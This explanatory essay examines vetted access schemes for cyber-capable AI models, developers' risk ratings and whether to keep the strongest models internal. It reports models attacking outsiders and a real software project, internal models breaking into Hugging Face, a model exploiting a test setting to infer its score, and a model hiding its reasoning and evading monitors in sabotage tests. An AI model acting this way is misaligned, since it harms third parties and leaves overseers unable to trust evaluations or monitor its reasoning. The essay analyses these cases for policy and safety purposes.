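Blocking harmless work does real harm when a model is this useful. Anthropic reports that its protein designers completed parts of the drug design process about ten times as fast with Mythos 5, and most biologists could not use the model in this way. Both companies reply that they start with broad safeguards and narrow them later. The drop in blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that Anthropic meant it. But Daybreak Blue users can no longer use OpenAI's newest models, so at least some defenders have less access to the best available model than they had in August.

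Vetting also gives private companies considerable power over who can defend themselves. O'Shei argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026) that vetting favours companies that can afford demanding contracts over the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies use. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which seems likely to favour large vendors. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026), but any company that approves some applicants and rejects others is doing this to some extent.

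People without access still benefit when a vetted user finds a flaw and the maker fixes it, as Firefox users did. Selected open-source maintainers can also get a version of OpenAI's security tools. This helps less when a small project receives hundreds of reports and has nobody to deal with them.

The other reply concerns timing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited period when defenders can use advanced AI before attackers widely have it. O'Shei accepts that a head start is useful but thinks it only gives defenders more time. If open-weight models follow about six months behind, the head start has to go to those who can fix the most software in that time. This is a good argument for including large vendors and equally for including the maintainers of widely used open-source code.

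### Stolen accounts and trusted users

Vetting works only if the person using an account is the person the company approved. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen trusted accounts and approved users who exceed their permitted scope. The company requires hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts programmatic requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered.

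Such measures reduce the danger, but it grows as more organisations are given access. If each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its access, a company that approves 100 organisations has about a 10% chance of at least one loss each year. With 5,000 organisations, it should expect about five. Criminals might also try harder to steal an account with access to a highly capable model, because it would be worth more to them.

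An account thief is still worse off than someone who has stolen a model's weights, because the provider can close the account. But in the case of the French-speaking activist, Anthropic took a month to stop a campaign that relied on stolen API keys, and the attacks on Zero Energy show that a capable agent can do a lot of damage in a day.

Checking users doesn't prevent a model's own misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute is about as trustworthy as a user can be, yet Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while working for the institute with the cyber classifiers off. A security company in a trusted access scheme might run the same kind of agent with the same safeguards removed. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak customers to run agents in a sandbox, away from the open internet, and to have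 an automatic reviewer check risky actions before they happen. These precautions would probably have prevented the July attack, but customers decide whether to take them.

### Developers' own ratings

This arrangement depends on developers judging their own models correctly, and they don't always treat similar models alike. In April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with its standard safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security tests found GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. An outsider couldn't easily tell whether OpenAI had better safeguards at the time, Anthropic was too cautious, or OpenAI was too relaxed.

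The definition of a threshold also leaves room for judgement. OpenAI's experts concluded that Astra could attack hardened systems after it broke into a browser and an operating system. But Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven in the top category. A company that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could have used these results to argue against one.

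The biology thresholds are even less firm. OpenAI gave Astra four tests for Critical ability, three of them new, and the model fell below the threshold on all four. OpenAI set the new tests' thresholds partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described them as preliminary. It also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. A model that falls below such a threshold may well be safe to release, but its rating is much less exact than it appears from the numbers.

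Developers can misjudge a model's conduct as well as its abilities. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8. But in the institute's later simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Opus 4.8. Both findings could be accurate, since Anthropic averaged over many kinds of behaviour and the institute looked for one kind in difficult conditions. Still, a customer who relied on Anthropic's summary would have been badly prepared for the July incident.

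OpenAI gave Astra the rating that would require the most time and money from the company, so commercial interest doesn't always determine the rating. Both companies also use outside testers, and the UK AI Security Institute later concluded that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating. Outside testing is a useful check on a rating that a company has already made, but it is less useful when a company underrates its model and gives outsiders little chance to test it.

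### Keeping the strongest models internal

The strictest way to restrict access to a model is to keep it inside the company. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

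The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI's published results support one of their concerns, that models are learning to hide their reasoning. The company asked several models to control what they wrote in their reasoning, for example by thinking about something unrelated to the question. Among passages of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

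A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may therefore become less effective as models improve, even though nobody has removed it. Monitors that also see the model's actions do better. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in its tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

Keeping a model internal would reduce misuse, because outsiders couldn't use it without stealing it or getting help from an employee. It does much less to prevent misconduct by the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, for example. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public service at the time would have prevented the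 incident. So the internal agents were more dangerous than the public ones in this case, partly because they had fewer safeguards.

Internal models may also have more opportunity to do damage. Developers use them to write code, run experiments and test other models, and this work can give the models access to valuable systems that no customer's agent would reach. This is why OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply before release. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

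Some people see a compromise in keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders products built on them. Claude Security already works roughly like this for enterprise customers who haven't joined the cyber programme. Such products would spread some of the benefits but leave the companies with even more control over who gets them.

### Beliefs and measured risk

Developers believe that removing safeguards from a more capable model is more dangerous. OpenAI gives approved individuals fewer refusals from GPT-6 Luna but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, and requires a second approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic spent two months building safeguards before offering a Mythos-class model to the public. Both companies accepted delays and annoyance from paying customers, which makes their stated concern more credible.

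A company might also want to avoid lawsuits or another government order like the one in June, and telling customers that a model is too dangerous for general release is a way of advertising it. Even if the concern is sincere, it comes mostly from capability tests and from reasoning about what attackers could do. Citing the Critical rating as further evidence alongside Astra's test results would therefore count the same results twice.

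None of these companies has published measurements of how much harm follows when it lifts the same safeguard from models of different capability. The access schemes make this harder to measure because, if they work, they prevent the harm that would justify them. But the companies do have relevant records. OpenAI could compare how often approved organisations misuse GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, and how often each model exceeds its permitted scope. The users and tasks would differ somewhat, and serious incidents might be too rare for a firm conclusion, but the comparison would show what vetted users and their agents do with fewer safeguards.
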